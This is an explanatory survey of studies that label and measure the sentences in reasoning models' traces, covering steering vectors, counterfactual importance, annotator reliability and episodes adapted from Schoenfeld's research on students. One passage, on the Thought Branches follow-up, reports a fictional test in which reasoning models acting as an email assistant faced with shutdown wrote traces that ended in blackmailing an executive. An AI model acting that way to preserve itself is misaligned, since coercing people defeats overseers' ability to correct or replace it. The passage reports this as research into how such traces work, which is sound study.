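The researchers found the same general difference between correct and wrong traces in 11 further combinations of models and datasets. In each, the model that wrote the traces also labeled them. These results suggest that the pattern holds beyond one model, but they can't be used to compare how often different models backtrack, because the annotator changed whenever the model did.

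## Eight sentence functions and their influence on the answer

Counting backtracks shows how often a model changes direction in its text, but not whether a given change corrects a wrong answer or makes no difference. Two papers with two authors in common tried to connect labels to effects. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) named six behaviors and altered a model's activations to make it write more or less of them. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) expanded the list to eight functions and measured how much the final answer depends on each sentence. It found that sentences expressing plans or doubts influence the answer more than calculations do. That finding rests on ten mathematics problems and on labels from GPT-4o, and later studies support only part of it.

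### Six behaviors

Venhoff and colleagues took their categories from the traces themselves. They read 100 reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, and looked for differences. They named six behaviors. Most of the examples below come from a trace in the paper about a riddle that asks for something with cities, forests and rivers but without houses, trees or water. (The answer is a map.)

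- Initialization: rephrasing the task and giving first thoughts.
- Deduction: drawing a conclusion from the current approach and assumptions.
- Knowledge augmentation: adding outside facts, such as "Rivers are defined by flowing water."
- Example testing: trying out a case to test an idea, such as a dry riverbed.
- Uncertainty estimation: stating confidence or doubt, as in "That might be a stretch, though."
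- Backtracking: abandoning the current approach for another, often after "Wait".

Backtracking is the only label on the list that is also one of Gandhi and colleagues' four behaviors. The list has no label for planning, and it covers checking a finished result only when the model checks it with an example.

GPT-4o assigned the labels, using a prompt with a one-line definition of each and an instruction to split any sentence that combined two behaviors. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes missed behaviors or found them where there were none. In their riddle example, the labeled version contains sentences about a deforested area and a dry riverbed that are missing from the response printed above it. Either the researchers shortened the printed response or GPT-4o changed the text as it labeled. Pardinas and colleagues guarded against such changes by requiring the labeled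 steps to reproduce the trace exactly.

The team then compared five distilled models with five baselines. The distilled models are Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. The baselines are models from the same families without that training. All ten models answered 100 tasks drawn from a set of 500 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written in ten categories: mathematical logic, spatial reasoning, verbal logic, pattern recognition, lateral thinking, causal reasoning, probabilistic thinking, systems thinking, creative problem solving and scientific reasoning.

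The distilled models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences per response, against 14.4 for the baselines. They devoted a larger share of those sentences to backtracking, uncertainty estimation and, to a lesser extent, example testing, and a smaller share to recalled knowledge. Initialization and deduction took up similar shares in both groups. The results pool all ten categories, so they don't show whether the same differences hold within individual categories such as lateral thinking or mathematics. The setup limited responses to 1,000 tokens, which would cut off many traces before the model had finished.

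### Steering a labeled behavior

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Venhoff and colleagues looked for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to each behavior. Their method, difference of means, subtracts one average from another:

u = (average activation where the behavior occurs) − (average activation over the whole dataset)

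If one of the numbers averages 2.0 in backtracking passages and 0.5 overall, the vector u has 1.5 in that position. For each labeled passage, the team used tokens within it and also the token just before it, to capture the point where the model begins the behavior. They scaled each vector to the size of a typical activation. To choose a layer, they estimated how strongly the vector would affect the model's next-token predictions at each layer, skipping early layers that mostly represent particular words.

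Adding the vector to the activations while the model writes should produce more of the behavior, and subtracting it should produce less. The team tested this on 50 new tasks with three distilled models and four behaviors, excluding initialization and deduction because every model does both. Adding the vectors for backtracking, uncertainty estimation and example testing raised the share of tokens with those labels, and subtracting them lowered it. The vectors for backtracking and uncertainty pointed partly in the same direction, which makes sense because models often express doubt before they change course.

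This is good evidence that the labels correspond to something in the models that researchers can manipulate, but weaker evidence that steering changes the reasoning itself, because the measured outcome was the amount of labeled text rather than the accuracy of the answers. A vector could make a model produce the phrases that GPT-4o labels as backtracking without making it reconsider anything. Ward and colleagues' steering results also point to this risk.

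### From six behaviors to eight functions

Bogdan and colleagues adapted the list for mathematics. The first and last examples in the table below are made up, and the others come from a trace in the paper that answers the bit-counting question.

| Function | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates or interprets the problem | "I need the number of bits in 66666 base 16." |
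| Plan generation | States or chooses a plan | "Let's try that approach to cross-verify." |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact, formula or detail without calculating | "Each digit represents a power of 16." |
| Active computation | Calculates or manipulates expressions | "So, 6×65536=393216" |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses confusion, re-evaluates or backtracks | "There's a discrepancy here." |
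| Result consolidation | Combines or summarizes intermediate results | "Now, according to this, it's 19 bits." |
| Self-checking | Verifies earlier steps | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." |
| Final answer emission | States the final answer | "Therefore, the answer is 19." |

Uncertainty estimation and backtracking are now a single function, uncertainty management. Example testing is gone, and plan generation, result consolidation, self-checking and final answers have their own labels. Active computation was the most common label in the team's traces (32.7% of sentences), followed by fact retrieval (20.1%), plan generation (15.5%) and uncertainty management (14.0%). Problem setup accounted for 2.4%, final answers for 0.7%, and result consolidation and self-checking together for the remaining sentences, about 15%.

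GPT-4o again assigned the labels. It received the problem and the whole trace as numbered sentences, and returned each sentence's function tags and a list of the earlier sentences it depended on. The prompt allowed one or more tags per sentence, plus "unknown" for sentences that fit none of the functions. The analysis uses only one function per sentence, but the paper gives no rule for choosing among several tags.

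The definitions also overlap. In the prompt, uncertainty management includes "proposing alternative plans", which is hard to distinguish from plan generation. In the bit-counting trace, GPT-4o labeled the sentence beginning "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value" as plan generation, but uncertainty management would fit too. This overlap matters little for claims about both functions together, but it makes comparisons between them unreliable.

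Counting self-checking sentences would greatly understate how much of this trace the model spent on checking. The paper prints 74 labeled sentences from the trace, and GPT-4o labeled only one of them self-checking: "Wait, let me check my calculations again." The model then repeated its entire conversion to decimal, and GPT-4o labeled those sums active computation. That label is accurate for each sentence alone, but it misses that the model was doing the sums to check its earlier work.

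### Measuring a sentence's influence

Bogdan and colleagues first measured influence with an older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer. After each sentence, they appended "Therefore, the final answer is", sampled 100 answers, and measured how much the distribution of answers had changed since the previous sentence. By this measure, active computation had the most influence.

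The drawback of forcing an answer is that this method attributes influence only to sentences that produce a result. In the bit-counting trace, the model first arrives at 20 bits and then decides to convert the number to decimal, which eventually leads it to 19. If the model has to answer right after that decision, it hasn't done the conversion yet, so the decision appears to have no influence. The method attributes all the influence to the later calculations, even though the decision made them almost inevitable.

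The team's alternative, counterfactual importance, lets the model finish. For a given sentence, it works as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence. Have the model write a new sentence there and continue to an answer, 100 times. Each continuation is called a rollout.
2. Keep the original sentence and have the model continue from it to an answer, also 100 times.
3. From the first group, discard rollouts whose new sentence means much the same as the original. A small embedding model converts sentences to vectors, and a replacement counts as different if its cosine similarity to the original is below 0.8, the median in the dataset.
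4. Compare the answers in the two groups using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

importance = Σ p(a) · ln[p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of rollouts that end in answer *a* when a different sentence replaces the original, q(a) is the share when the original stays, and the sum covers all answers. If the replacements lead to 19 and 20 equally often, while the original leads to 19 in 90% of rollouts and to 20 in 10%, the importance is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. The importance is 0 if the two distributions are identical.

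A sentence can't change an answer that is always the same, so the researchers selected ten problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved 25 to 75% of the time. They found these by running the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. For each of the ten, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. They excluded sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts give the same answer.

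Plan generation and uncertainty management had higher counterfactual importance than fact retrieval and active computation. Self-checking had lower importance, and final answers had the lowest.

In the bit-counting trace, the sentence in which the model decided to convert to decimal had the highest importance. The paper lists five alternatives that the model wrote at the same point. Two of them, including "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", led to the correct answer. The other three, including a suggestion to convert the first few digits to binary, led to wrong answers. Most of the five would count as planning, but the answer depended on which plan the model chose, and the label doesn't record that.

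Attention gives some further support. Attention heads determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, and the heads that concentrate on a few sentences focused most on planning, uncertainty and self-checking. But the attention a sentence received was only weakly correlated with its effect on later sentences (0.22), and the researchers note that a sentence's position also affects these scores. Self-checking received a lot of attention despite its low counterfactual importance, so attention alone is a poor guide to what changes the answer.

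### Reliability of the labels

Neither paper reports comparing GPT-4o's labels with human ones. Ward and colleagues' results suggest that this matters, since GPT-4o labeled some of their backtracking sentences as estimating uncertainty. Merging the two categories, as Bogdan and colleagues did, removes that error but doesn't prevent confusion between uncertainty and planning or between checking and calculating.

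The team trained a logistic regression probe to predict the labels from the model's last-layer activations, averaged over each sentence. They kept all sentences from a trace together so that they never tested the probe on a trace it had trained on. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each function, was 0.71. It correctly identified 74% of active computation sentences, 79% of uncertainty management sentences and 83% of problem setup sentences.

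Because GPT-4o produced the training labels, the 0.71 measures how well activations predict GPT-4o's labels. The team also didn't report how well a classifier would do with only the words. Jeong and colleagues made that comparison for their own labels and found that a classifier using only the words achieved most of the performance of one using activations.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, show how much a probe's accuracy can depend on the labeling method. They inserted an error into a model's reasoning and labeled each continuation by whether the model ignored the error, explicitly corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer. A probe predicted these labels with 99.9% accuracy when a keyword rule assigned most of them, but with 75.0% accuracy on the same activations when a language model assigned them. The keyword labels partly reflected which kind of error the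 researchers had inserted, and the probe had learned to detect that.

Among the continuations that did not follow the error, the share labeled as ignoring it ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the labeling prompt, depending on how strictly the prompt defined a correction. Two human annotators agreed well on 500 continuations (Cohen's kappa 0.93) and found fewer corrections than the model did with the main prompt. So people can label reflection consistently, but a model annotator's count of it may depend more on the prompt than on the traces.

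### Position, wording and ten problems

Planning might seem influential only because it tends to come early, when more of the reasoning is still undecided. Some evidence suggests that position matters. In Jia and Mu's experiments, an error inserted a quarter of the way through led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for one inserted three quarters of the way through. The less common functions in Bogdan and colleagues' data follow the same pattern. Problem setup comes early and has fairly high importance, self-checking comes mostly in the second half and has less, and final answers come last and have the least. Bogdan and colleagues plot each function's average importance against its average position, but they don't compare functions at the same position, which would separate the effect of function from the effect of position.

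Wording affects the measure through step 3, which discards replacements similar to the original sentence. After "5 digits, 4 bits each", nearly every replacement will be some version of 5 × 4 = 20, so few rollouts pass the filter. According to the paper, estimates from fewer than ten are unreliable. The filter might also explain the low scores for calculations. Many embedding models give "5 × 4 = 20" and "5 × 4 = 24" similar embeddings. If the filter treats them as having the same meaning, it discards the replacements that would show how much a correct calculation matters. Noise probably doesn't explain the low scores, because KL divergence can't be negative, so noise tends to push it up.

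A low importance score shows that a calculation was predictable in context, not that the model could do without it. If the model would do the same sum one sentence later anyway, replacing the sum changes nothing, even though the answer depends on that sum.

The 20 traces contain about 2,900 sentences, but sentences about the same problem share the same traps, so the number of independent cases is closer to ten. The researchers repeated the experiment on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with 10 correct and 10 incorrect traces, and again found planning and uncertainty more important than calculation and recall. This is useful evidence that the result does not depend on Qwen. But the replication used the same ten questions, and both models learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, so it provides little evidence about other problems or models that reason differently.

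### When removed content comes back

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with several of the same authors, addresses sentences whose content reappears after resampling. It defines resilience as the number of resamplings needed before a sentence's content stops reappearing. It also introduces a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, which counts only rollouts in which nothing similar to the sentence appears anywhere later.

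They applied both measures to a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Four reasoning models each produced 20 traces that ended in blackmail. GPT-4.1-mini labeled the sentences with functions suited to the story, such as identifying leverage, planning and self-preservation. Under the original measure, all of the functions had similar importance. Under the stricter measure, planning stood out as more important, and statements about self-preservation had almost no importance (0.001 to 0.003).

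The result for self-preservation is convincing because the labeling rules put any plan that emphasized survival into that category, which should have raised its score. The result for planning is less convincing because some of planning's importance follows from how the researchers selected the rollouts. A rollout will seldom end in blackmail if the model never writes anything resembling a plan to blackmail. The similar scores under the original measure suggest that the differences found in mathematics may not carry over to other tasks.

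### Other models and subjects

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, applied the eight functions to Qwen3 models with a different measure of influence. They object that KL divergence has no direction. In the example above, a sentence that led to 20 in 90% of rollouts would score the same 0.51 as one that led to 19 in 90%. KL also rises when probability moves between two irrelevant wrong answers. Du and colleagues instead use advantage, a concept from reinforcement learning:

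advantage = P(same final answer, after the step) − P(same final answer, before the step)

Du and colleagues estimated each probability from 50 rollouts. Comparing neighboring steps in pairs is noisy at that sample size and can reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more. By the same formula, the 100 rollouts in Bogdan and colleagues' study would lower that threshold to about 20 points. Du and colleagues therefore looked for points where the probability moved to a new level and stayed there, which let them pool many steps on each side. They called a step consequential if the change was very likely greater than 10 points. When they split the rollouts in half and used one half to check the other, 97 to 99% of these steps held up, compared with 10 to 36% of steps chosen by pairwise tests.

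Consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8% of steps for Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off and a smaller share with it on. In correct answers from the reasoning mode, active computation and uncertainty management were the functions most often consequential. Only the result for uncertainty management agrees with the earlier study. The computation result likely differs partly because a model with 1.7 billion parameters often gets calculations wrong, so getting one right improves its chances. Du and colleagues also measured how often each function passed a threshold rather than its average importance, and they did not filter out similar replacements. The ranking varied by dataset, with uncertainty management first on two sets of AIME problems and active computation first on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

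With reasoning on, 61% of responses had no turning point because they were more likely than not to reach the correct answer at every step. Bogdan and colleagues left out the problems their model solved most reliably, where such responses should be most common, so their results describe how sentences work when the outcome is uncertain.

The ranking changed more in a legal setting. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz spent five days adapting the method to invented criminal cases, in which a model had to give a verdict of guilty or innocent. They resampled traces from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 18 cases where its verdict varied. Most of the influential sentences were fact retrieval, and the researchers suggest that legal judgment depends more on gathering facts and less on planning. But fact retrieval includes restating details of the problem, which the models did constantly, so a random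 sample of sentences would also have contained a lot of it. The researchers didn't report whether fact retrieval was overrepresented among the influential sentences. Their work mainly shows that the ranking from mathematics can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

### Deleting and corrupting steps

Two papers test more directly whether a model needs its written steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) deleted single steps or replaced them with repetitions of "Let me think..." to look for different roles among the steps. The experiments gave negative results, which the paper attributes to redundancy, because a model can recover the answer from the steps that remain. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports something similar for ten questions. It corrupted a step, let the model continue, and scored the step by how often the answer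 then became wrong. Removing low-scoring steps raised the average score of the rest from 0.41 to 0.88, which suggests that many of the original steps were dispensable.

Macar and colleagues argue that handwritten edits to a trace can understate a step's influence, because a model may ignore text it would never have written. In the blackmail scenario, inserting handwritten doubts or ethical objections barely changed the outcome. When they resampled until the model itself wrote a sentence with the same meaning, the effect was much larger, and some insertions eliminated the blackmail. The objection is weaker in mathematics, where handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan 64.7% of the time and resampled ones 55.1%.

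Jia and Mu found that the effect of a corrupted step depends mostly on how hard the task is for the model. They changed one step in a correct solution, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model without reasoning training, gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The BIG-Bench Hard figure is probably too high, because human annotators disagreed with many of its labels. On multistep arithmetic, a wrong number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

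The last figure qualifies the finding that calculations have low importance. Resampling tests what happens when the model writes something else it might plausibly have written, and for a routine sum the replacement is usually also correct. Corruption tests what happens when the sum is wrong. A calculation can score low on the first test and high on the second, so the claim that planning matters more than calculation holds only for resampling.

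A version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output followed the inserted errors less often, in 2.7 to 16.8% of cases. But Jia and Mu inserted these errors into the solution that the model writes after its trace, when it had already worked through the problem. The low rates therefore don't show that it would also resist an error in the trace itself.

### Telling influential steps from their text

Sentences with the same function can differ in how much they influence the answer, so a reader can't always find the turning points in a trace by reading it. Du and colleagues give an example from a geometry problem. The model first suggests that it may have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. An annotator would probably give both sentences the same label. The first left the probability of reaching the final answer unchanged, while the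 second raised it from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to a sign error.

They then tested whether language models could identify consequential steps from the text. Even after training for the task, the models did poorly on correct solutions. Of the 0.5% of steps the models ranked most influential, only 8 to 16% were consequential, compared with about 72% for a ranking based on a second set of rollouts. On incorrect solutions they reached 55 to 60%, close to the limit, perhaps because many of those solutions go wrong at the final answer, which is easy to spot. These figures are for Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning off, where consequential steps are more common. A functional label contains less information than the full text, so it is unlikely to do better at finding the sentence that changed an answer.

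## Problem-solving episodes taken from research on students

Venhoff and colleagues found their six behaviors by reading traces. An older set of labels comes from research on how students solve mathematics problems. Education researcher Alan Schoenfeld recorded people thinking aloud and divided each session into episodes, stretches of work with one function, such as planning or verifying. In 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland adapted his episodes to reasoning models in two papers. The first covers 38 labeled responses from DeepSeek-R1, and the second covers 1,500 from 15 models.

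A detailed guidebook made model annotators much better at applying these labels. But neither paper reports how well human annotators agree with each other, and two models that match the human labels equally well can still produce very different counts of verification.

### Students thinking aloud

Schoenfeld wanted to explain why people fail at problems they know enough mathematics to solve. Schoenfeld (1981), in *Episodes and Executive Decisions in Mathematical Problem Solving*, studied the "managerial" side of the work and its effect on success or failure. Schoenfeld (2014) later attributed the outcome of an attempt to a person's mathematical knowledge, strategies, monitoring, and beliefs about mathematics and themselves. The episodes are mainly a tool for studying monitoring, which means tracking how the work is going and changing course if it is going badly.

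In *Learning to think mathematically*, Schoenfeld draws each problem-solving session as a graph, with minutes along the bottom and six activities up the side: read, analyze, explore, plan, implement and verify. Slides with the same title describe one session in which two students had to find the largest triangle whose corners lie on a circle. They guessed that it was equilateral and started calculating its area. Twenty minutes later, Schoenfeld asked how knowing the area would help them, and they couldn't say.

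The graph for a mathematician working on a hard two-part problem looked very different. He spent more than half of his time making sense of the problem, and he dropped unpromising ideas quickly. He solved it, although he had fewer of the relevant facts at hand than most of the students who tried it. These graphs show monitoring as small triangles on the timeline instead of as a seventh activity. Each triangle on his graph marks a moment when he commented on his progress, for example by saying that he didn't know where to start.

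Schoenfeld had more than a hundred recordings of high school and college students working on unfamiliar problems. In about 60% of the attempts, the students chose an approach quickly and never reconsidered it. He then taught a course in which he kept asking students what they were doing, why, and how it would help. After the course, fewer than 20% of attempts followed that pattern, and students solved more problems.

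It is less clear how reliably people can divide a session into episodes. Scott (1994), in *Profiles of Some Non-Routine Problem Solving Episodes*, reports that Schoenfeld called this easy in his 1985 book. Scott found it harder when he tried the method on sessions about sums of consecutive whole numbers, though he gives no agreement figure. His main difficulty was telling analysis from planning and implementing. Someone who works out one consequence after another might be analyzing, or might be making and carrying out a series of small plans. Scott labeled such passages analysis by default, but observed that analysis looks like a string of short plans and their execution when examined closely enough.

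The choice made little difference to Scott, because he would have drawn the same conclusions about a person's control either way. It matters more to researchers who count labels, especially if they label every sentence.

Silence caused a further problem. One of Scott's subjects, a former Mathematical Olympiad competitor, often fell silent for 10 to 20 seconds, almost always just before changing activity, so he was probably making decisions that the recording missed. Scott also found that good control does not guarantee success. A doctoral student in topology showed a great deal of control but made the least progress of the three cases Scott describes, because he never tried a few small examples, which a pair of first-year students had done.

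### Labels at two levels

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) were the first to try applying the episodes to traces, in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*. They collected DeepSeek-R1's responses to 1,385 mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. They labeled 38 of these responses by hand, two for each of the 19 skills the test covers. The 38 responses contain 915 paragraphs and 3,087 sentences, or about 81 sentences each.

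Schoenfeld's episodes can last for minutes, and a long episode can contain short steps of other kinds. For example, a model checking its answer by another method might write, "Next, I'll find the slope of the second line." The sentence announces a plan, but its purpose is to verify. Li, Zhang and colleagues call this "Plan during Verify" and handled it by labeling at two levels.

Each paragraph gets one of three labels for its role in the whole response. General covers the first attempt at a solution, Explore covers departures from it to try other possibilities, and Verify covers checks of a result. Every paragraph of a check is labeled Verify, even one that contains only algebra. Each sentence then gets one of seven labels for its function. The examples in this table come from the paper, and some are shortened.

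| Sentence label | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Repeats information from the question | "The question asks us to find the value of x" |
| Analyze | Recalls theory, introduces symbols or draws a definite inference | "According to the Pythagorean theorem" |
| Plan | Announces the next step | "Next, we will differentiate both sides" |
| Implement | Carries out a step, usually a calculation | "Substituting x = 3 into the equation, we get" |
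| Explore | Suggests a possibility without committing to it | "Maybe we can try substituting different values" |
| Verify | Judges whether a result or method is right | "Let me double-check my calculations" |
| Monitor | Pauses or hesitates, with little content | "But wait, hold on." |

Labeling at two levels solves a problem with Bogdan and colleagues' eight functions. Using those functions, GPT-4o labeled the sums in a check only as active computation. With two levels, the sums would be labeled as Implement sentences within Verify paragraphs, so the labels would record both what the model wrote and what it was for.

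The Monitor label is narrower than Schoenfeld's idea of monitoring. It would fit the mathematician's remark that he didn't know where to start, but his comment that he needed only one more technique to finish would probably be labeled Plan. After the course, a student stopped a long calculation, saying it was getting them nowhere and they should start over. This was clearly good monitoring, but an annotator using this guidebook might label the judgment Verify and the decision Plan. The scheme also has no label for backtracking. A low share of Monitor sentences therefore doesn't mean that a model fails to keep track of its progress.

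### The guidebook and its effect

Two of the researchers each labeled five responses using a draft guidebook, then revised the guidebook. Three trained annotators labeled the rest. Li, Zhang and colleagues write that training continued until the annotators reached a certain level of agreement, but they don't report that level or any other measure of human agreement. A model annotator's accuracy in their study is therefore how often it matches human labels whose consistency is unknown.

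Parts of the guidebook are hard to apply consistently. Under its rules, Analyze never involves concrete calculation, which belongs to Implement. Yet a list of difficult cases assigns the calculation of a line's slope to Analyze because the model was not following a procedure it had already set out. Annotators therefore have to decide whether a calculation follows a plan, which is much the same problem that Scott had with students. The list also assigns "Wait, 7/4 times 4 is 7" to Analyze because such a small check is part of the working, though a different scheme could reasonably call it verification.

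The team tested three model annotators with and without the guidebook, and with and without labeled examples. The table shows their percentage accuracy on paragraphs, then on sentences.

| Model | Neither | Examples | Guidebook | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.4 / 59.5 | 55.9 / 60.4 | 74.0 / 67.6 | 75.7 / 68.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.0 / 59.0 | 64.7 / 62.8 | 72.3 / 65.5 | 69.7 / 62.6 |
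| GPT-4o | 38.8 / 47.5 | 53.7 / 50.4 | 65.6 / 57.7 | 71.4 / 60.9 |

The guidebook raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 8 percentage points on sentences and by 30 on paragraphs. One likely reason for the difference is that the meanings of "Read" and "Implement" are roughly clear from their names, but "General" has a special meaning here that only the guidebook explains. Examples helped less than the guidebook, and adding them to it made Gemini less accurate.

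The researchers also set aside 30% of the data as a test set and trained smaller classifiers on the rest. The best one, based on the language model BERT, labeled 73.2% of the test sentences correctly (Cohen's kappa 0.671). GPT-4.1 with the guidebook and examples reached 80.5% (kappa 0.764).

That result is hard to reconcile with the 68.1% in the table above, which GPT-4.1 scored on all the labeled data, apparently with the same setup. If both figures are right, GPT-4.1 scored only about 63% on the other 70% of the data. The paper doesn't explain this gap. If the researchers split the sentences at random, chance probably doesn't explain it either, because the score on a test set of about 930 sentences would seldom differ from the score on all the data by more than 3 points. They may have changed the prompt or the examples between the two tests.

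The share of human labels marked Verify also differs slightly between the paper's error tables, at 20.3% in GPT-4.1's and 18.4% in BERT's, so the team may not have tested the two models on exactly the same sentences. The 68.1% figure is the more cautious estimate of how well GPT-4.1 applies the scheme.

In the test set, GPT-4.1's most common error was choosing Verify where the humans had chosen Analyze (4.8% of all sentences), followed by Verify in place of Implement (3.2%) and Explore in place of Analyze (2.3%). The paper's text also lists Implement in place of Verify among the main confusions, but the figure in its table is 0.3%. Because the errors were mostly in one direction, GPT-4.1 labeled 28.4% of the sentences Verify, while the humans labeled 20.3%. GPT-4.1 may have labeled some calculations Verify because they were in a paragraph whose purpose was to check something.

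The human labels also show which functions tend to follow each other. An Implement sentence came next after 40% of Plan sentences and 63% of Implement sentences. Li, Zhang and colleagues interpret this order as strong alignment with human behavior, but they present no corresponding figures for people. The guidebook also makes some of the result likely, because it defines Plan as announcing a step the solver is about to take.

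### Fifteen models under one scheme

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, applied the episodes on a much larger scale and named their method ThinkARM. They added an eighth label, Answer, for sentences that state a final or provisional answer, and removed the paragraph labels to make the data easier to collect and compare. Without paragraph labels, the problem of "Plan during Verify" returns. A calculation that serves as a check now counts only as Implement, so the Verify share leaves out much of the work of checking.

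The team had 15 models answer 100 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of Olympiad-level mathematics. The responses contain 410,991 sentences. They include both the trace and the answer after it for the seven open reasoning models, but only the text a user would see for the other eight.

To choose an annotation model, the researchers labeled every response to nine of the problems by hand. They gave each candidate model the guidebook, the problem, the full response and the labels of earlier sentences, and asked for a short reason with each label. GPT-5 matched the human labels on 86.3% of sentences and GPT-4.1 on 86.1%, both with a kappa of 0.83. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro had slightly lower kappas of 0.79 and 0.76. The team chose GPT-5 to label everything else. The paper gives the size of the hand-labeled set as 7,067 sentences, but the error tables contain 7,799. The accuracy figures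 fit if 7,067 counts only the sentences from reasoning models.

GPT-4.1 did far better here than in the first study. The revised guidebook, added context, requests for reasons and more consistent human labels could all have contributed, but no experiment tested them separately. Li, Fan and colleagues don't report how well the human labelers agreed with each other either.

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 look interchangeable by kappa, but adding up their labels in the error tables shows a large difference:

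| Label | Humans | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyze | 1,407 | 1,115 | 1,561 |
| Plan | 774 | 637 | 890 |
| Implement | 2,666 | 2,976 | 2,670 |
| Explore | 654 | 677 | 562 |
| Verify | 1,148 | 1,249 | 855 |
| Monitor | 445 | 392 | 521 |

GPT-5 labeled 46% more of the same sentences as verification than GPT-4.1 did, and 29% fewer as analysis. GPT-4.1 had overcounted verification on the SAT questions, but here it undercounted verification by a quarter. A high kappa therefore doesn't make a label's total reliable, and comparing label shares between studies that use different annotators is unsafe. Comparing traces from several models is safer when GPT-5 labels them all, provided it makes similar errors on each model. Its most frequent error was labeling Analyze sentences as Implement, which it did 225 times, again at the boundary that Scott found ambiguous.

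Li, Fan and colleagues also found that vocabulary differs between labels. "Suspect" and "maybe" are typical of Explore, while "confusing" and "messy" are typical of Monitor. They take this as evidence that the labels capture real differences in behavior. But the guidebook lists "maybe" and "perhaps" as signs of Explore, so an annotator who follows it will produce some of these differences automatically.

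### How the models divide their text

This table shows the percentage of each model's tokens under each label and its average response length in tokens. The first seven models are the open reasoning models, the next five answered without a reasoning trace, and the last three are commercial reasoning models whose traces the researchers could not see.

| Model | Read | Analyze | Plan | Implement | Explore | Verify | Answer | Monitor | Tokens |
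|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 | 30.8 | 5.7 | 36.4 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 9,250 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4.2 | 26.9 | 4.2 | 34.4 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 9,897 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.8 | 25.8 | 4.4 | 36.5 | 12.2 | 12.0 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 8,831 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3.1 | 25.2 | 4.8 | 36.5 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 9,598 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.0 | 24.5 | 6.3 | 35.7 | 14.0 | 11.1 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 12,504 |
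| Phi-4-Reasoning | 4.2 | 27.8 | 6.4 | 37.5 | 11.6 | 8.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 9,957 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 2.9 | 25.6 | 7.8 | 36.9 | 11.6 | 10.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 12,931 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 22.7 | 13.0 | 40.8 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 0.8 | 690 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.6 | 19.2 | 4.3 | 61.2 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 1,115 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 22.8 | 13.6 | 45.6 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 0.7 | 700 |
| Phi-4 | 4.9 | 15.7 | 6.7 | 64.1 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 1,316 |
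| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 6.9 | 13.0 | 6.8 | 65.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2,649 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.6 | 28.0 | 6.5 | 52.3 | 0.4 | 6.8 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 2,290 |
| o1-mini | 9.4 | 23.0 | 8.6 | 42.0 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 11.3 | 0.7 | 563 |
| o3-mini | 6.2 | 31.9 | 8.0 | 35.3 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 3.0 | 1,027 |

Explore separates the groups most clearly. It takes up 9 to 14% of the open reasoning models' text and at most 2.6% of any other model's. Verify also separates them, but less clearly. Three of the five models without reasoning spend most of their tokens on Implement. The paper says this of models without reasoning in general, but GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B spend less than half.

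Qwen3-32B offers the cleanest comparison because the same model appears with its reasoning mode on and off. Turning the mode on added proportionally far more searching and checking than calculation. The average Implement text grew from 1,742 tokens to 4,767, a little less than threefold, while Verify grew from 91 tokens to 1,363 and Explore from 26 to 1,495.

The commercial reasoning models resemble ordinary models in this table because the table covers only their final answers. Their hidden traces may contain much exploration.

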